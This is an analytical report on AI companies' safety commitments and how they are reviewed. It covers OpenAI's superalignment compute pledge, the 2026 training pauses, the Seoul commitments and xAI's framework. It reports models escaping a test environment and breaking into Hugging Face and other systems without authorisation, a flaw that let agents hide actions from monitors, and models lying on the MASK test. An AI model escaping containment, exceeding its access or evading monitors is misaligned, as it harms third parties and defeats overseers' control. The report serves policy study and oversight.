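OpenAI made a larger promise than any on Anthropic's roadmap but set no schedule for reporting on it. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it then had as a provisional budget for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training because their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

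### A fifth of the compute "secured to date"

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Nobody knew how much compute the problem needed, so the figure was a placeholder. Leike called it "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

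The wording leaves the amount unclear, because "secured" might mean only chips already running or might also include chips on order. A developer with 100 units of capacity running and 300 on order would have pledged 20 units on the first reading and 80 on the second.

Later in the announcement, OpenAI wrote "over the next four years" but gave no amount for each year. The South China Morning Post reported a pledge of 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include everything OpenAI would buy by 2027.

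Suppose a developer can do 100 units of computing a year when it makes such a pledge, and its capacity doubles every year.

| Year | Total capacity | A fifth of the original capacity, every year | A fifth of one original year, spread over four | A fifth of each year's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 40 (20%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 80 (20%) |
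| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 160 (20%) |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 300 (20%) |

Alignment research would get 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. "To date" fits the two smaller readings better, because it limits the base to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Even under those readings, OpenAI could leave most of the promised compute until the final year.

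A fixed amount of compute is easier to plan around, and a developer can reasonably hesitate to promise a fifth of purchases it hasn't made yet. But alignment researchers often need to experiment on models close to the frontier, and those models keep requiring more compute. If one such experiment takes 5 units in the first year and the requirement doubles annually, a budget of 20 units a year covers four experiments in the first year but only half of one in the fourth.

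It is also unclear whose work counts towards the pledge. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected "many teams to contribute", and AIwire reports that most of the existing alignment team joined the new one. Some of the pledged compute could therefore have gone to work OpenAI was already doing. Under a broad enough definition, a company could also count routine safety operations, such as monitoring, towards a pledge without doing any new research. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity being monitored, though this figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

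### What became of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never given it the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its wider research.

OpenAI could argue that it hadn't broken the pledge. Other teams' work might count towards it, and fewer than 11 of the 48 months had passed, so equal monthly shares would have given the team only about 22 per cent of the total by then. Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have sympathised with the team. Still, there were several of them, their account fits Leike's, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that contradict it. Because OpenAI hadn't pledged a yearly amount, the team couldn't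 show that it was behind.

The four-year pledge ends in July 2027. OpenAI did not promise to report how much of the compute it used, either during the four years or at the end. It said only that it planned to share more about its research roadmap "in the future". Even a continuing resolution sets an annual rate that auditors can compare with what an agency spent.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported that its models had entered real computer systems without authorisation during security tests.

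OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. On 7 August it said it would slow development of Astra, a forthcoming model with potentially dangerous hacking abilities, until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also informed the US administration.

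OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. In RL, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its results. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold while OpenAI gathered "more evidence of alignment". Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026).

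OpenAI announced after the pause that it had lasted two weeks, and didn't say it had set an end date in advance. It had used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and the pause may simply have lasted until that work was done.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said that new safety and security requirements were in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In its published tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra did so in none.

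These results are encouraging for Astra, but the restarted run was for later versions of it, and further training can change how a model behaves. OpenAI only outlined its new training requirements and didn't publish the evidence that this run met them.

Anthropic described its own pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations. Both had since resumed under new precautions, including an automated monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. The outside organisations also had to check that their test environments were sealed and tell the model explicitly what it must not do.

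Anthropic had also paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings where its models practise, "for several weeks". Most RL had resumed by the end of August. Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated monitor was ready. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* calls the evaluation pause relatively minor and the training pause plausibly much more expensive, though smaller than OpenAI's. The comparison is hard to check because Anthropic didn't say how much training it had stopped.

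Press coverage in August shows how little outsiders knew. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's position that its most capable models needed no pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest report. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training. Both statements could be true, since a developer can pause training in certain environments without stopping a model's training altogether.

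### The September pause and its late announcement

In September a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI restarted RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that was holding back because OpenAI had paused could therefore have kept doing so for about three weeks after the pause ended.

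OpenAI published a fuller explanation this time. It had used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and they found flaws in nearly every service still connected in some way to the internet (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws and had found no trivial way for agents to get out without its monitors detecting them.

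OpenAI also kept one restriction, training frontier models without access to the live internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company didn't explain what those improvements would look like. OpenAI therefore ended the broad halt but kept a narrower one with no review date.

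| What stopped | Stated length or condition | Restart | When OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed the restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: RL on latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced afterwards | By 18 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | More evidence of alignment and a more secure training environment | 28 August | 1 September |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | New precautions in place | By 31 August | 31 August |
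| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | "Several weeks"; then review or a new monitor for those still closed | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October | 23 October |

### OpenAI's unfinished framework

OpenAI said it slowed Astra because of its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's counterpart to the Anthropic policy that had dropped an unconditional pledge to pause. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

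On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. The models that had attacked Hugging Face during pre-release testing were not in that category, so the framework's extra protection for development didn't cover them.

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the framework to bring training and deployment safeguards together, but set no deadline. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The guidelines were early, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize them.

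OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December. On 5 November it was still using the Critical rating, for a specialised hacking model (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). But its practice had changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

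A framework rewritten in early September would have missed the lessons of the incident later that month, which was a reason to wait. But OpenAI could have published an interim version with a revision date. Until it issues a new text, outsiders can't easily tell which practices in its blog posts are firm requirements and which are just what it currently does.

The posts also contain little information about who ordered the pauses or approved the restarts. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, which leaves unclear whether either body examined the restart on 28 August or 1 October. Anthropic also didn't say who made the decisions about its summer pauses.

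OpenAI has a clearer rule for individual alerts. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI hasn't published a similar default for a disagreement about restarting a large training run.

### An end date or a condition

The clearest example of a fixed-length halt is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic made the decision independently of any security incidents.

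Fixing the length of a halt limits what a company loses, which makes the halt easier to accept. Staff know when work will resume, and other developers can decide whether to wait for the same period. But six weeks may be too long or too short for the safeguards.

Suppose a developer halts training to build safeguards, which have a 50 per cent chance of taking two weeks, a 30 per cent chance of taking six, and a 20 per cent chance of taking twelve. A fixed six-week halt would waste two weeks on average, because half the time the safeguards would be ready four weeks early. It would also lead to an average of 1.2 weeks of training without adequate safeguards, because a fifth of the time they would be ready six weeks after training resumed.

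A halt that ends exactly when the safeguards are ready lasts 5.2 weeks on average and avoids both problems. But the developer has to judge readiness honestly. If it always loses patience after two weeks and declares the safeguards adequate, it trains without them for an average of

$$0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.2 \text{ weeks}.$$

If the developer loses patience with probability *b*, the condition leads to an average of 3.2*b* weeks of unsafe training. This is less than the 1.2 weeks under the fixed date only if *b* is below 1.2/3.2, or 37.5 per cent.

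Developers face considerable pressure to end a pause early, because each extra week weakens their competitive position while the benefit of waiting remains uncertain. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's leaders said the September pause hurt the company competitively. InfoCom adds that OpenAI had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

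Even a patient developer can misjudge whether a condition has been met. In a follow-up to its August post, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. If Anthropic had used those tests to decide when to end a halt, it might have restarted in the mistaken belief that the condition had been met.

Anthropic's work earlier in the year shows what companies can achieve by setting conditions in advance. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict exit criteria for each team. Most teams had met them by early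 summer.

The same account shows how people can weaken a condition when they apply it. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The company also hasn't published the teams' exit criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

A developer could use both a minimum length and a condition. In the example, suppose training can't resume until six weeks have passed and the safeguards are ready, but the developer drops the safeguards requirement 37.5 per cent of the time. Average unsafe training falls from 1.2 weeks to 0.45. The average halt lasts 6.75 weeks, compared with four under the condition alone, so combining the two is worthwhile only if unsafe training does enough harm to justify the longer delay.

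### Checking a halt from outside

Outsiders can check a pause's end date more easily than they can check whether the developer delayed any training. To confirm Anthropic's six-week delay, they would need to know when it had planned to begin pretraining and whether it used the computing power for other training in the meantime. A company could announce a delay that it already expected because it was short of chips.

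When a commitment depends on a condition, outsiders need to know what counts as adequate and whether the company met that standard. OpenAI's agents had found a flaw in a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's maintainers published a record of it. This independent evidence supports the claim in OpenAI's October account that it tested its defences seriously, but it can't show that the defences were good enough for training to resume.

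METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. The day before OpenAI announced its restart, they reported several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

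OpenAI has since agreed to give outside evaluators more access, signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company examining whether training encouraged models to work covertly against OpenAI, and whether monitors would catch models that did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

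Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, much less than Apollo's four months. Evaluators who started only after a pause began would probably finish long after training had resumed, so they would need to be inside the company already to check a restart in time.

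## Shared deadlines in the Seoul commitments and later pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own dates for some of their promises and set no dates for others. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies accepted a shared deadline, promising to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nobody had settled how much risk from an AI model is too much, so each company had to write its own provisional answer.

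### What the companies had to publish

The signatories included the large American developers, along with Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, called the agreement a world first.

The text of the pledge is in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of them, describe the safeguards that would keep risk below them, and state what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

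The companies could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. The main constraint was that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Even if the governments had succeeded, the companies would have had to finish their own thresholds at about the same time, with little chance to take the shared ones into account.

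The pledge set a date only for publishing the frameworks. Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why, but they didn't have to review it by any particular date. The pledge named nobody to check the frameworks and included no penalty for failing to publish one.

### Who published

Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline (MLex (2025)). This brought the number of signatories to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, had 11 entries in early 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the list had 12 entries by March, and the total was still 12 in the study's December edition.

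| Record by December 2025 | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Framework published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Framework published by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

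So companies that missed the deadline mostly didn't publish late. They didn't publish at all, at least in the ten months that followed.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, graded the sixteen original signatories. Anthropic got the highest mark, a B-, and six companies got an F (The Midas Project (2025)). Ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole pledge. Only six of them had no framework of the required kind on METR's list, so at least four, including Meta and xAI, must have published a framework and still fallen short. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including those that had published on time.

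METR notes that listing a framework doesn't mean endorsing its content. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its other promises. The Seoul signatories had agreed to report publicly on what their models could do, but within two months of the deadline Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

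### xAI's promised revision

Elon Musk's company xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. xAI (2025) wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months," which meant by 10 May. A second copy, in a file dated 20 February, had the same wording, which would have moved the date to 20 May.

All eleven thresholds in xAI's draft were placeholders. For example, xAI wrote "X%" as the limit on a test of practical virology and suggested 15 per cent, although the best models at the time scored 35.4 per cent. xAI gave an existing model's score for four of the tests, and each score was already above the suggested limit. It promised to choose the tests and set the thresholds in a later version. The draft applied only to models "not currently in development", so it covered nothing that xAI had released or was training.

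*xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported on 13 May that the deadline had passed without any acknowledgement from the company. Both this article and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) credited The Midas Project with noticing. In July xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024, so the draft didn't cover that model.

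xAI published the revised framework on 20 August 2025, 102 days after its own deadline and a little over six months after the Seoul one. Press coverage and poor grades seem to have been the only consequences of the delay.

The new text applied to xAI's current models. xAI had worked with outside experts to identify which steps in making a biological or chemical weapon its filters should block. But only two numerical limits replaced the eleven placeholders. xAI would deploy a system if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI planned to add more thresholds but gave no date.

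Some promises also became weaker. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent threat of serious harm and "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. The August version said that xAI "may" do either. The draft treated safeguards as adequate only if a model stayed within the thresholds, except where the benefits of release might outweigh the risks. The August version kept that exception but said only that the need for safeguards "may depend" on test results.

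### A weak limit, and a breach of it

In the MASK test, a model answers the same question twice, once in a neutral setting and once under pressure to lie. In one example, the model first says whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. It then answers a tourist's email as a marketing assistant who must persuade people to visit. If the two answers conflict, the test counts a lie.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that this test has almost nothing to do with losing control of an AI system. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could behave honestly during the test so that the company would deploy it. Limiting lies to half of cases is also generous, because a model can avoid lying by refusing to answer. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63 per cent of cases, answered honestly in 14 per cent, and evaded the question or gave no clear answer in the rest.

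These criticisms are persuasive, but the limit had some force, since Grok 2 would have failed it. The next model xAI released, Grok Code Fast 1, also exceeded it. xAI launched the model a week after publishing the framework, and it lied in 71.9 per cent of cases, according to Gallagher's 2026 article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The framework had no exemption for coding models, though its exception for releases whose benefits outweigh their risks could be interpreted to cover almost anything. Gallagher adds that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just below the limit at 49 per cent.

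xAI has since revised the framework twice:

| Version | Numerical limits for release | Next review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | Eleven placeholders with suggested values | Within three months |
| 20 August 2025 | Two | No date |
| 30 December 2025 | The same two | No date for the framework |
| 30 June 2026 | None stated | Full risk assessment at least once a year; framework reviewed "periodically" |

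In the December version, xAI stated that it complied with California's SB 53 and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which lowered the casualty threshold it focused on from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The June version follows the EU's code of practice in the risks it covers. In it, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The policy now includes a yearly assessment, but no longer gives the numerical limits that let outsiders notice a breach. A model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on MASK wouldn't clearly break any of its rules.

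### The pledges of September 2026

By mid-2026 the voluntary promises were weakening across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. The institute's July safety index, which covers more than the frameworks, gave no company more than a C+. Anthropic received that grade, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed.

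In September, after the summer's security incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. These pledges provide for reviewers, which the Seoul pledge lacked, but they don't appear to have had a deadline like Seoul's.

OpenAI still acted fairly quickly, signing its agreements with Apollo and the three other groups about nine weeks later. Apollo's access will presumably end after four months unless OpenAI renews the agreement, which therefore resembles a rule with a sunset clause whose renewal depends partly on the company under review. The access Anthropic gave METR to study its research may count towards Anthropic's own pledge. Its proposal on embedded evaluators, due by 15 December, wouldn't by itself allow an evaluator to work inside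 the company.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks.

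The accord doesn't appear to set a date by which a company must appoint its auditor, or to specify what happens if the company doesn't. It is also unclear whether the accord has led any of the six companies to appoint one. An auditor could improve on the Seoul arrangement, in which companies judged themselves, but only if the company's rules are specific enough to audit. For example, an auditor of xAI's June framework could confirm that xAI had carried out a yearly assessment, but would struggle to show that xAI had accepted too much risk.

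### Whether the shared deadline was worth having

The best evidence that the Seoul deadline worked is when companies published their frameworks. xAI dated a framework full of blanks on the day it was due, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Nvidia signed three days before the deadline and had a framework by March. A common date also made the signatories easy to compare, because a tracker could list all sixteen in one table and show which had nothing to report.

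Not every framework resulted from the deadline. METR notes that several companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Others might have done so without a deadline as customers and lawmakers began to ask for them. The deadline also had little effect on the six signatories that still had no framework ten months later.

The argument against the deadline is that it rewarded companies for publishing a framework, whatever its content. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project worried about companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them. A thin framework may be worse than none if people conclude from it that somebody has dealt with the problem. Frameworks required by law can be thin too. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish and follow frameworks but, as Gallagher points out, let the companies decide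 most of the content. She reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with SB 53 and kept its more detailed policy voluntary.

Gallagher's other cases show that outsiders can use even an imperfect framework to make a company defend how it reads its own rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics argued that its framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. The same month, Google updated its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but the company at first answered that its evaluations of the older model still applied. It later added that it had carried out further evaluations.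 In both cases, nobody had the authority to rule on whether the company's reading was correct.

The deadline probably did more good than harm, because critics can challenge a weak framework more easily than a missing one. The benefit depended on how specific the frameworks were. The MASK limit was a poor measure of danger, but it exposed a breach within a week because it was numerical and xAI published its models' scores. The governments had asked for thresholds that people could check, but gave nobody the job of sending back frameworks that lacked them. They also set no second deadline. One a year after Paris would have required xAI to publish its revised thresholds alongside everyone else's, and would have given the six companies with no framework another public date to publish one.

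## The cases compared and a specimen clause for an AI developer

The arrangements below differ most in who reviews them and in what happens if nobody acts.

| Arrangement | Open question | Date or trigger | Evidence required | Reviewer | If nobody acts | Outcome by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US continuing resolutions | How much to spend on each activity | An expiry date | None | Congress | Funding lapses | Usually another extension |
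| EU provisional twelfths | How much to spend on each activity | Start of the financial year | None | Parliament and Council | Capped monthly spending | Used four times |
| Cancer Drugs Fund since 2016 | Whether a drug is worth its price | End of data collection, within five years | Agreed data on patients | NICE | The drug stays in the fund if NICE is late | 34 of 39 drugs won routine funding |
| WTO moratorium | What it covers and costs | Ministerial conferences | None set | All members | It lapses | Lapsed in March after repeated renewals |
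| EU message scanning | Whether scanning is proportionate | An expiry date | Yearly company reports | Commission, Parliament and Council | It lapses | Lapsed in April, restored in July |
| US air quality standards | How pollutants affect health | Every five years | A review of new research | EPA, with an independent committee | The old limit stays | Reviews often late |
| EU compute threshold | Which models are most dangerous | None | None | Commission | The number stays | Unchanged |
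| California's compute threshold | Which models are most dangerous | 1 January each year from 2027 | A yearly assessment | State technology department, then Legislature | The number stays | First report not yet due |
| EU high-risk duties | What technical standards should require | December 2027 and August 2028 | None | Parliament and Council | The duties start | Postponed once |
| Anthropic's ASL-4 tests | How to recognise the next level of danger | Before first training ASL-3 models | Defined tests | Anthropic | No stated consequence | Promise dropped in 2025 |
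| Anthropic's roadmap | Which safety projects will work | A date for each goal | Depends on the goal | Anthropic | Anthropic must report the miss | Some goals met, others moved or retired |
| OpenAI's compute pledge | How much compute alignment needs | July 2027, with no earlier review | None | Nobody | No stated consequence | Team dissolved in 2024 |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Whether training can safely resume | Mostly a condition | Not fully published | OpenAI | The pause continues | Training resumed within weeks |
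| Seoul commitments | How much risk is too much | 10 February 2025 | A published framework | Nobody | No stated consequence | 12 of 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025 |

Fourteen arrangements can't prove which conditions make a review work, especially because the good features tend to occur together. The drugs fund, for example, has most of them, while the Seoul commitments have few. But there is much less reason to think a condition matters if an arrangement did well without it or badly with it.

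### Seven conditions tested

A review can settle a question only if someone can answer it by the review date. The drugs fund supports this condition, and so does Anthropic's contest between automated and human attacks, which produced a clear result early. In American budget disputes, no new evidence was coming, and most deadlines led to another extension. But the European twelfths and the WTO moratorium were useful without any prospect of an answer, because they gave the parties an arrangement they could tolerate while they disagreed. The condition therefore applies to commitments meant for learning.

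Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, add that settling a question has little practical value if every answer leads to the same action. Their main example is duck hunting in North America. Each summer the US Fish and Wildlife Service chooses between three sets of hunting rules and a closed season. Scientists have competing hypotheses about how hunting affects survival and how crowding affects breeding, so the service uses four models, one for each combination. Every year it compares the models' predictions with the number of ducks counted and gives more weight to the most accurate models. If two models start with equal weight, and one gives the observed count a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, their weights become 75 and 25 per cent. The new weights influence the next year's rules.

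The duck scheme depends on counting ducks, and Williams and Brown warn that managers are always tempted to cut monitoring because it is so expensive. IRGC's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) includes systematic evidence-gathering in its definition of planned adaptation, but says research is often the weaker part of real systems. England's two cancer drugs funds are the best evidence for paying someone to gather evidence. Almost nothing was learned from the first, which made data optional, so the second specified the data in advance. Even so, NHS data was rarely used in NICE's model, which shows that paying for evidence doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. Missed commitments can also be noticed without such payment, as when the Midas Project noticed xAI's missed deadline although the Seoul signatories had paid no one to look.

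The record is more mixed for a default that hurts those who would stall. It works on drug companies, which lose their chance of routine funding if their evidence is incomplete. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, a draft report for ACUS, found that American agencies put significant resources into reviews when Congress would otherwise have to rescue their programmes. They don't conclude that rules should expire, because instability also does harm. Continuing resolutions and the EU's budgets count against the condition, since a painful default mostly produces extensions in the first case, and the EU usually agrees its budgets on time under a mild default. A harsh default is therefore not enough if the parties can extend the arrangement without giving anything up.

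An outside reviewer can reach a conclusion that the company hasn't. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, according to Anthropic's August Risk Report, its models had not reached the threshold for dramatically faster research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's review may not have caused this, since Zinner notes that investors had been told in an earlier filing that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it.

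Outside reviewers also work under restrictions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days, let Anthropic edit the summary, and didn't set out to verify compliance with any threshold.

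Separating the reviewer from the promiser can also mean losing expertise. Bennear and Wiener describe two American agencies that made opposite choices. The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, gives reviews to staff who didn't analyse the original rule, to protect objectivity. The EPA keeps the same specialists on the science of air pollution, because it struggled to meet its deadlines when it started each review afresh. Anthropic's red-teaming result was fairly convincing even though Anthropic judged it, because the company had set the comparison in advance. A developer can get most of the benefit of separation by having outsiders take the measurement and letting its own board decide what to do, within limits it has already published.

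Requiring a published reason for any weakening of a commitment makes the change visible but does little to prevent it. Outsiders know about most of Anthropic's revisions because the company logs and explains them, but it still narrowed its security standard eight days before activating the protections, and gave its reasons. The EU also explained at length why it was postponing its high-risk duties. Published reasons are more useful if they come with a notice period.

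Whether rivals must face the same duty depends on how much the promise disadvantages the company that makes it. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge to pause mainly because its rivals weren't bound, and OpenAI's leaders said the September pause hurt them competitively. Yet both companies paused some training in 2026 without any shared duty, and Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks without an incident to prompt it. The Seoul signatories did share a duty, and eight of the 20 still hadn't published the required kind of framework ten months after the deadline. A company can probably keep a short promise alone if doing so puts it at little disadvantage, but an open-ended promise is much harder to keep while competitors aren't bound.

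### When learning by doing is unsuitable

The remaining condition is that the interim position can be reversed. Natural resource managers have decades of experience with this problem through adaptive management, in which they treat rules as experiments and adjust them as results come in. *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* (Huang 2011) describes the approach as inappropriate when there is only one decision to make, when its outcome is irreversible, or when nobody will be able to change it later.

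An interim policy has to be reversible, even if some of the acts under it aren't. The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties supports this condition, because systems sold during the delay may stay exempt permanently. Tecartus is consistent with it. Nobody can undo an infusion, but NICE can change its decision for future patients based on what it learns from those already treated.

An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't take them back, so a review six months later could change little. A review is more useful when the developer has committed computing power to a safety problem, because it can change the amount the next month.

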